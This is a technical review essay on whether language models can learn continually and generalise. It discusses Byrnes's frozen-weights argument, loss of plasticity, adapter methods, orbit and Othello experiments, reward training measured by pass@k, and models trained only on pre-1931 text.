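Suppose an agent has room to store one number and must predict a quantity that is always 10 in one town and 20 in another. If it spends equal time in each and can't change its number, the choice with the lowest average squared error is 15, which is wrong by 5 in both towns. An agent that relearns the number after each move is wrong only briefly. But an agent that could store both numbers and tell the towns apart would do better still, even if it could no longer learn. The hypothesis therefore depends on there always being more towns than the agent can store numbers for.

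It also explains why Sutton and Javed reject synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates. Javed said that to get a drone to navigate by echolocation, experts would first have to work out what the right data looked like. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers must have repeatedly compared the simulator with real roads and corrected it, and asked why the agent couldn't do this itself. His reply shows that someone has to keep learning from the world, but that could be the engineers rather than the agent.

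*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea a mathematical form. It treats the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can act as a computer within Conway's Game of Life. However large the agent grows, the environment is larger. The paper scores agents on "interactivity", which its experiments measure as how much an agent reduces its prediction error by continuing to learn, compared with an agent that has stopped. By this standard, any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. But that result depends heavily on the choice of score, and it doesn't show that a frozen system would do badly at designing drugs or proving theorems.

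The hypothesis also does not determine where the learning has to happen. A language model with frozen weights can still learn in context. Javed agreed that context can store some of what an agent learns but said that the weights must be able to change too. He gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

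### Byrnes's argument about frozen networks

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2026) gives a more detailed argument that context can't replace changes to the weights. Byrnes starts with a network that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning. It begins with random weights, changes them after experience, and improves over a million steps. A transformer watches all of this and learns to predict each move. Engineers then freeze its weights and let it play on. Byrnes asks whether the transformer would continue to improve and eventually play better than anything it saw.

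Byrnes thinks a transformer trained to imitate a player that is still learning could not continue the player's learning. An imitator with unlimited computing power could search through every possible program, find the player's learning rule and run it, but a real transformer can only do what its fixed layers can compute. To carry on where the player left off, it would have to represent the player's weights in its activations and reproduce the effect of millions of updates to them. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run those steps, in which case the learning comes from that algorithm and not from the imitator.

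He accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a few steps of this kind. He also thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, since its training text covers category theory. But he thinks it can't imitate someone spending years building a field the text doesn't cover. He distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring new ways of thinking, and says no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

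Byrnes says he is not arguing that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also takes no position in the post on how far today's leading models depend on imitation.

Although the post's title refers to imitation, the argument is about frozen weights and a limit on what a network can compute without changing them. A commenter pointed out that this limit would apply to a transformer however engineers had set its weights. Byrnes agreed that he also held the broader view that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen network to keep learning either.

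Byrnes gives no bound, so it is unclear how strict that limit is. A frozen network would only need to keep improving, not reproduce another learner's weights exactly. Researchers have trained transformers on records of other agents learning and reported that the transformers learn to learn, but Byrnes thinks the researchers confuse learning a method with learning the recorded agent's strategy. He proposes a good test, which is to end the record well before the agent reaches its best performance and see whether the transformer improves beyond what the record shows.

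One commenter tried something similar on a small scale, training a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to imitate a standard rule for choosing among options with unknown rewards. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning up to step 100. But following that rule only requires tracking how often each option has been tried and how much reward it gave, which is far less information than a game-playing network contains.

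### Learning linear algebra from a textbook

In the comments, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which researchers train a language model on text containing no linear algebra or anything derived from it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its input, without updating its weights, and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer. He predicted that the model would fail.

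His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who understands multiplying by a matrix, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A student spends weeks learning these concepts, and the earlier ones become familiar as her brain changes. Her notes help because she changed as she wrote them. If she could send them back to her earlier self, that self would still need weeks to understand them.

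The dispute that followed is about serial depth, the number of successive steps a network can take, each using the result of the one before. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed about the current word and earlier words, but nothing passes from a higher layer to a lower one. A longer textbook gives the network more words to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. If understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than there are layers, the network can't do it in one pass.

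A commenter disagreed with Byrnes, arguing that written reasoning removes this limit. The last layer produces a token, the program adds it to the input, and the first layer can use it on the next pass. With 100 layers and 1,000 written tokens, a calculation could have up to 100,000 successive steps. The model could write an explanation of a matrix that its early layers could easily process, and then build on it.

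Byrnes answered that the written explanation is no different from additional textbook text. The network processes it with the same weights as before, so if no textbook can explain eigenvectors in a single pass, the model's own notes can't either. His opponent thought reinforcement learning might train a model to write unusually useful notes for itself, and to detect when an explanation wasn't working and try another. The opponent conceded that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient.

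Another commenter stressed how little information each generated token carries forward. A layer's activity consists of thousands of numbers, but a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A thousand tokens can carry much more, and when the model processes a new token, each layer can also draw on the stored activity of earlier tokens, though only from the same layer or lower ones.

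There is good evidence, including the addition test by Sinha and colleagues, that writing lets a model carry out longer chains of familiar operations. Byrnes could reply that the models in that test had understood addition since pretraining. His argument is convincing for a single pass but unproven for a model that writes as it learns, because nobody has shown that a useful explanation can't be built up from familiar terms. Nobody had run his experiment when he proposed it, but models trained only on text up to a historical date could provide a similar test.

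Even if Byrnes is right, it is uncertain how much a system could achieve without this ability. His opponent argued that automating AI research might require few concepts as new as linear algebra once was, because the relevant fields already exist and have plenty of unfinished work. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also says that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new subject more efficiently than a language model, but language models have still reached new insights.

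### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

If context is not enough, the weights have to change, which brings back the technical problems that led companies to freeze them. The older problem is catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes them to (1, 1) to fit an example in which the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. The model then trains only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so only the first weight changes, and training ends at (3, 1). The model gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one is now 4. The weights (3, −1) would fit both examples, but reaching them requires changing the second weight.

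Mixing old examples with new ones prevents forgetting, but it requires storing the old examples and training on them again. Sutton called forgetting "totally curable" by another method, which gives each weight its own learning rate. Most weights would have tiny rates, so a new example would change only the few that needed to change. The network would learn these rates during training.

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which long training makes a network worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it with a long series of small image-recognition tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Pairing up the 1,000 categories of ImageNet gives about half a million tasks of roughly equal difficulty. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others. It got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By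 the 2,000th, it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

The same thing happened in two other settings. When the researchers taught a larger network to recognize 100 categories of picture, adding five at a time, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning for about three million training steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt, although nothing in its environment had changed. In both networks, many units had become inactive or redundant.

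The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training:

1. For each unit in the network, the program keeps a running average of how strongly the unit is active, multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. This measures how much the rest of the network uses it.
2. Every so often, the program picks the least-used unit, ignoring any that it has recently replaced.
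3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't immediately disturb what the network already does.
4. Gradient descent then finds a use for the new unit, or leaves it to be replaced later.

In the 100-category experiment, this replaced about one unit in the last 512-unit layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity. Two existing methods that keep weights small also helped on the series of ImageNet tasks. Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough for continual learning, but that deep networks have no inherent problem with it. This is a real objection to pure gradient descent, but in these experiments a small random addition was enough to overcome it.

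The networks were small, and none was a language model. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) therefore trained transformers with between 5 million and 314 million weights (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

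Training on the other languages initially helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but further training eventually made every model learn it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models, and only after the seventh for a model with 83 million weights. It began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the model's size. A decline also appeared when the researchers mixed the languages instead of switching between them, so sudden changes of task were not the only cause.

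*What are the real problems of continual learning?* is more optimistic. Companies already put language models through pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in sequence, which wouldn't work if forgetting or loss of plasticity were severe at that scale. The essay cites evidence that larger and pretrained networks forget less, and that knowledge that seems lost often survives in the network and is easy to recover. It argues that the remaining weakness is cumulative learning. Someone who has mastered hundreds of mathematical ideas learns the next one faster, but language models get less of this benefit than one would expect from so much training.

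These findings are compatible, because a few long phases of training are much less demanding than learning indefinitely, and the largest model that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested was about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The trend in their results suggests that a model of commercial size would start to lose plasticity much later, but they haven't measured when this would happen or whether it would matter in practice.

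### Notes, adapters and updates

Commercial systems mostly avoid these problems by giving a frozen model a longer input or letting it keep written notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares such methods with several that change the weights, using the same small model, Qwen3-8B, in most of its tests. One test used Wikipedia facts that had changed between monthly snapshots and also checked whether the model still knew facts that had stayed the same. Another trained the model on companies' annual reports, one year at a time, to predict whether a company's share price would rise in the next 30 days.

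| Method | What changes | Updating facts | Predicting share prices in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt (GEPA) | The instructions | Learned the most new facts but got worse on unchanged ones | Got worse |
| Self-distillation (SDFT), which keeps the model close to its previous version | All weights | Score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Rose to about 62% correct |
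| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | All weights | Improved, with no clear cost to unchanged facts | Got worse |
| Compressed documents (Cartridges) | A small added component | Little change | Steady at about 55–58% |

No method did well at everything. Reinforcement learning handled clear corrections well but failed when the reward was mostly noise, and self-distillation did the reverse. When the model was given three unrelated subjects in turn, rewriting the prompt improved its finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology.

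Notes helped more when agents did a chain of tasks in an email program, where each step depended on the last. They raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, though the rate still fell towards zero as the chains approached ten steps. The comparison supports Javed's view that systems need both context and changes to the weights. But the main model was small and did not use written reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of notes.

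Another approach is to turn a document directly into weights. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to train a second network that reads a document and produces an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's weights. The adapter is meant to let the model answer questions as if the document were still in its input. Making the adapter takes less than a second and requires no further gradient steps.

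In one test, the document contained a four-digit number hidden among irrelevant text. The language model could take in only about 8,000 tokens at a time, but with an adapter it recalled the number almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens. On SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions, it achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's top prediction for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points higher than without the adapter. The system had not yet been trained on real tasks.

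With these methods, a system can change its weights quickly after release. But Byrnes calls recalling a number or a passage keeping track of information, and when a commenter mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, he replied that it didn't count as real continual learning. A better test would be whether a stack of adapters made from successive chapters lets a model understand a later chapter that it otherwise couldn't.

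Some new benchmarks come closer to testing this. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) has six domains with hidden patterns that a model can't know from pretraining, so the model can improve only by using its earlier attempts. On an ordinary test, by contrast, a stronger model may do better from the start without learning anything during the test. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents long sequences of office assignments that build on earlier ones, and marks the work against 16,125 criteria. The models' weights stay frozen, but the surrounding software can keep notes and other records between tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that continual learning remains a key challenge for these agents.

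### Whether a training loop answers the objection

Engineers could also alternate between using a language model and training it. A program would save the model's successful attempts, and gradient descent would train the model on them before the next round of use. In a looser sense this already happens over months, as companies use what they learn from one model to train the next. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested treating such a series of models as a single learner.

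Byrnes claims only that a frozen network can't do the learning by itself, and he accepts that a program which keeps running gradient descent, as the loop does, would be a genuine continual learner. If the loop works, it is a counterexample to the bolder claim that no system built on a language model can learn on the job. People judge general intelligence by what a whole system can do. It would be odd to disqualify a system because its learning rule is in a separate program, since the Breakout player's learning rule is also separate from its weights.

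People disagree about whether the loop would work. Byrnes doubts that language models could develop useful new concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help. A commenter pointed to a recent system that seemed to make mathematical progress in this way. Byrnes replied that it relied on the proof checker Lean to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. That is a fair point about subjects that have no verifier, but mathematics has one, and there is no reason not to use it.

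Javed thinks the algorithms he and Sutton favour could train a foundation model but not update an existing one, because the network has to learn how to learn while it is acquiring its knowledge. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that notes, retrieval and distillation may already be enough in combination, and that the main obstacle to using them together may be cost. It also allows that something more fundamental may have to change, such as the sharp division between what a model learns in context and what it learns in its weights.

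Javed asked who would generate synthetic data if all the engineers at the leading companies went on holiday, and the same question applies to the loop. If people have to choose each batch of examples and decide when to train, the loop can keep a model up to date, but people are doing part of the learning. The loop would meet the objection much more fully if it could select its own examples and detect when an update had done harm.

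## Experiments that train models under controlled conditions

When Patel cited language models' success on Olympiad problems, Sutton replied that nobody knows what was in those models' training data. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a model themselves on data they generated or selected. They then know every training example, and often the rule that produced the examples, so they can test whether the model learned the rule or found some other way to predict the data.

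The drawback of these experiments is that the networks are small. The orbit-predicting network described below has 109 million weights, about 1/3,700 of the number in Llama 3.1 405B, and it learned from only one kind of data. Its failure can show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a certain kind of understanding, but not whether a far larger network trained on more varied data would fail in the same way.

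### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler discovered in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the law that explains them.

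They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, 20 billion tokens in all, and trained the transformer to predict each next position. It did this almost perfectly for solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer had already represented something like this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces. For the planets of our solar system, it received 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest badly. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the transformer's predictions. The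 program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions. None was Newton's, and three left out the distance.

As a check, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search program then found Newton's law every time. This comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because the simple method received each planet's mass directly, and that mass can barely be inferred from the planet's path. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path around a sun. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by giving the transformer two true force values from each test system. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass didn't matter, and the transformer still did badly.

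They also ran a small test on three commercial models of the time: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's full path and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The models had presumably read Newton's law many times, but knowing it in words evidently didn't ensure that they would recognise it in a column of numbers.

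### The board inside an Othello model

Earlier experiments seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. The transformer was never shown a board, but it came to encode the state of the board in its internal activity, as Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) recount in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Many people took this as evidence that predicting a sequence can produce a world model.

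Later analysis, however, suggested that the network tracks the board with many local rules, whereas a person would learn one rule for turning over discs and apply it everywhere. One of these local rules updates three particular squares when a player has just moved to A4 and the two squares next to it are occupied.

Vafa and colleagues trained their own Othello models, and the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled examples and examined its guesses for other sequences of moves. Two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same guess, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84,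 so learning to predict moves hadn't improved either score.

When the models made errors, they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that such a model recovers "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves, which is all that its training rewarded.

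The two sets of findings are compatible. Li and colleagues showed that the network contains information about the board, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on that information when learning something new from a few examples. Information can be present but hard to use, as in a telephone directory, which lists addresses but is sorted by name, so it is hard to work out who lives next door to whom.

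Although the transformer failed the stricter test with arbitrary labels, it had learned a good deal from predicting moves that it could use on another task. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to identify which player had more discs on the board, the transformer that had first learned to predict moves got 95.6% right, against 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

### Ellipses or forces

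Another difference is that predicting legal Othello moves requires knowing most of the board, whereas Kepler predicted orbits without knowing about forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains the orbit result.

Liu and colleagues first found a fault in how the original transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after 20 billion tokens, it had learned only a blurred map of space. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers, but then small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to make good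 predictions from slightly wrong inputs. This is a small example of training a model to tolerate the compounding errors that LeCun considers fatal.

The network still didn't represent forces well until the researchers limited how far back it could look. They measured how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity:

| Earlier positions available | Accuracy for the force (R²) | Accuracy for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
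|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

With a long record, the network fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done. With two positions, it had to do something closer to Newton's calculation. A standard approximation shows why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, bends the path. A network that is given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it must calculate something equivalent to the acceleration to predict accurately.

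This suggests that gradient descent was not the obstacle, since the same method produced both kinds of solution. The objective was part of the problem, because the networks with longer records predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone would favour the ellipse. Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two, which fits Sutton's complaint that researchers supply the generalisation. They could answer that in much of physics what happens next depends only on the immediate past, and that assuming this reveals little about gravity. But they looked for forces only inside the network and didn't repeat the test of Vafa and colleagues, so we don't know whether the Newtonian version would learn new force problems any faster.

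### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared gradient descent more directly with another way of finding a network. Each of their networks draws a single picture, taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows everything the network can do. Researchers can also display each internal unit's activity as a picture.

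One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the program randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next generation. Visitors had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting. In one line of descent, the images became symmetrical early on, later resembled a face and eventually became a skull. The researchers gave the second network the same architecture and random starting weights, then used gradient descent to train it to produce a skull that looks identical to the first.

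The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing a single weight might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, and most changes kept the two sides symmetrical. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing any weight produced a meaningless distortion. Its units showed irregular patches, and none before the last layer was symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, because the network represents one idea, such as the shape of a skull's side, in several unconnected places, and features that should be independent share weights, so changing one disturbs others. They compare it to a program full of copy-pasted code, which may run perfectly but is hard to extend.

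The result proves that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still differ greatly in how easily they can change, and that gradient descent can miss a well-organised solution that exists in the same architecture. But it doesn't establish that gradient descent causes the disorder. Kumar and colleagues point out that evolution also produces bloated networks when the target is a fixed picture, so the fixed target may matter more than the method. The test also favours the evolved network. Picbreeder worked by changing networks slightly and keeping those whose images people liked, so the evolved network's ancestors had already survived many rounds of something close to the test, whereas the second network's training never rewarded the ability to draw a different skull.

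Two later papers found that gradient descent can do better with help. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, replaced its other weights with random ones and retrained it by gradient descent. Some of its units became symmetrical. The researchers also repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others and retrained what was left, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units more orderly. To score the results, they had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object after each weight changed. Three standard ways of shrinking a network scored zero, while theirs scored above zero. The benefit was largest at a particular number of layers and fell quickly with more or fewer, so gradient descent could find well-organised solutions but could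 easily miss them.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the internal activity of the first, and rewarded the first for being accurate and for having activity that was easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. Two members of the team, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull experiment.

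They also tried the method on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. An ordinary transformer learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. The added reward typically reduced the steps needed to solve new examples by a factor of about 12, not counting the work of training the second network. The earlier paper had suggested that good representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. These results make it more likely that gradient descent with a better objective would be enough.

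It is unclear how far the skull result extends to large language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave a wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have acquired one general procedure, or it may have learned enough separate ones that the gaps don't show. Later models also show some evidence of piecemeal methods. When researchers traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59, they found that it relied partly on a rough rule for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50.

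A single picture is also an unusually poor setting for learning general rules. The skull network had only one skull to reproduce, whereas addition appears in a vast number of contexts in a language model's training data, so a shared procedure would lower the model's loss across all of them. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetrical. They doubt that more data would solve the problem entirely, because data is always scarce at the frontier of knowledge. If they are right, large models would be worst organised in the areas where discoveries happen. This is still a hypothesis, and the skull experiment shows only that good performance can't rule it out.

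Their argument also makes Wilson's account of simplicity less reassuring, because the shortest description of one skull might not include anything that could make the skull wink.

### Whether reward training adds new abilities

Companies train their models extensively after pretraining, which could repair some of the faults that pretraining leaves. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model abilities its base model lacks, or only makes it use existing abilities more reliably.

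They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they generated n attempts, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one attempt in four is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%.

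A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and a harder one in 2%. Reward training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The averages for the two problems are then:

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

In Yue and colleagues' comparison, the base model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts. Testing only single attempts would not have shown that the trained model can no longer solve the harder problem.

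They found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about nine percentage points ahead when both models had 128 attempts. The researchers also followed a 7-billion-weight model through training and tested it on problems it hadn't trained on:

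| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 competition problems, the same base model solved 23, and another reward-trained version of it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so it could have produced such solutions itself.

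Yue and colleagues say that base models "consistently" overtake trained ones, but their results include exceptions. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the problems in the table, three scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. On an easier set, all six did. The evidence that this training added little to the models' abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always reduces them.

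Training a model to copy a stronger model's written reasoning did expand what it could solve. The trained model beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This complicates the argument from imitation, because copying gave a model new abilities, while learning from its own successes did not. However, the result leaves open how the stronger model acquired those abilities.

In Yue and colleagues' explanation, AlphaZero could start from random play because a board game allows few moves at each turn. A language model has far too many possible continuations for that, so it relies on pretraining to suggest plausible ones. But attempts that depart far from those suggestions nearly always fail, and training then makes them even rarer. The chess network that Miłosz and colleagues trained by self-play similarly recovered no solution that had started below about 5%.

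*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k is a flawed measure because it credits correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which become more common as the number of attempts grows. Counting only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, it found a benefit from reward training at every number of attempts. This is a serious objection to the mathematics results. Yue and colleagues had anticipated it by checking some solutions by hand, but only for a small number of hard problems. The objection explains the crossover in programming less easily, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

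Another challenge comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argues that reward training can take a model beyond its base if it follows a curriculum, usually one that moves from easier problems to harder ones. Suppose a problem requires two unusual steps, and the base model takes each 1% of the time. It will succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. Training that samples eight attempts per problem, as Yue and colleagues' did, will almost never produce a success to reward. If training on easier problems first raises the chance of each step to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem in about a quarter of its attempts.

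Other researchers agree with Yue and colleagues. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that reward training mainly activates or rearranges abilities already in the base model.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to lack an ability. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their base models found correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. If only practical numbers of attempts count, training that makes a one-in-10,000 success common gives the model a new ability, even though no single step was new. Their result also applies only to training in which the model gives one answer and receives one reward, not to all reward training. They suggest that longer training, better exploration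 and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities that theirs did not.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

All these experiments give a small model a narrow task. Some researchers have instead trained models on a broad range of text from before a historical date. Such models can be used to test whether a model can reach or absorb ideas that nobody had written down by that date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained only on text from before 1931. The team's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training computation. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model called TypewriterLM. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918 and lists several other models of this kind.

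| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B (several versions) | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |

So far the tests have mostly measured whether the cutoff works. Levine and colleagues measured the probability that a model of this kind assigned to short descriptions of historical events. According to the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, events after the cutoff were more improbable to the model, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the improbability levelled off. Luo and colleagues built a test of 2,344 events to measure their model's knowledge and check whether it keeps to its cutoff.

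It is hard to verify that a model's training data contains no text written after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model and measures its surprise at chronicles that historians compiled after 1840. Surprise rose as "a ramp, not a step", starting before the 1840 cutoff. It also rose in other models trained on old texts, whether or not their training data stopped at 1840. Such a curve mostly reflects how much the training data covers each period, so it can't prove that no later text slipped in.

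Being surprised by the moon landing is very different from being unable to understand it. No published test seems to have examined whether one of these models can learn a later body of theory well enough to use it, as in Byrnes's linear algebra thought experiment, or work one out for itself. The talkie models would make a reasonable test possible. Claude Shannon published his theory of information in 1948, using mathematics that was familiar long before 1931. Its concepts build on one another, and its exercises have numerical answers that a program can check. Researchers could give the older model new exercises under four conditions:

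- It receives no textbook.
- It receives the relevant chapters in its input, with its weights frozen.
- It receives the same chapters and can also write and revise notes over many rounds.
- It trains on the chapters by gradient descent before answering.

If the second condition gave poor results and the third good ones, Byrnes would be wrong that a model's own notes can't make up for frozen weights. If only the fourth worked, that would support his view. The researchers would also need exercises of similar difficulty from a subject covered in the older model's training text, because a model that fails those as well may be too weak. The modern twin would show what a model of this size can do when its training text already covers the subject being tested. They should use the base version of talkie, because the chat version was trained further with another language model as judge, and a modern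 judge could have introduced modern ideas.

Testing whether a model can reach a later idea unaided is harder, because anyone who writes the question knows the answer and may give it away. One solution is to use a question that people asked before anyone knew the answer. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any statement of formal logic is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Researchers could give a model the question in its original wording, allow thousands of attempts and check any proof it produced. A model with 13 billion weights would very probably fail, and that failure would tell us little. A series of larger models with the same cutoff would be much more informative, especially if some also had reward training on problems from before 1931, but there may not be enough old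 text to train them well.

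## Tests of finished models on altered and unfamiliar problems

Outsiders cannot inspect all of a commercial model's training data, so researchers test whether the model has learned general rules by giving it new problems or altered versions of problems it has probably seen in training. Gary Marcus and François Chollet both expected language models to do badly on such tests, but for different reasons.

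### What Marcus and Chollet predict

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on. In an experiment he published in 1998, a small network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even and so ended in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network tended to return 1110.

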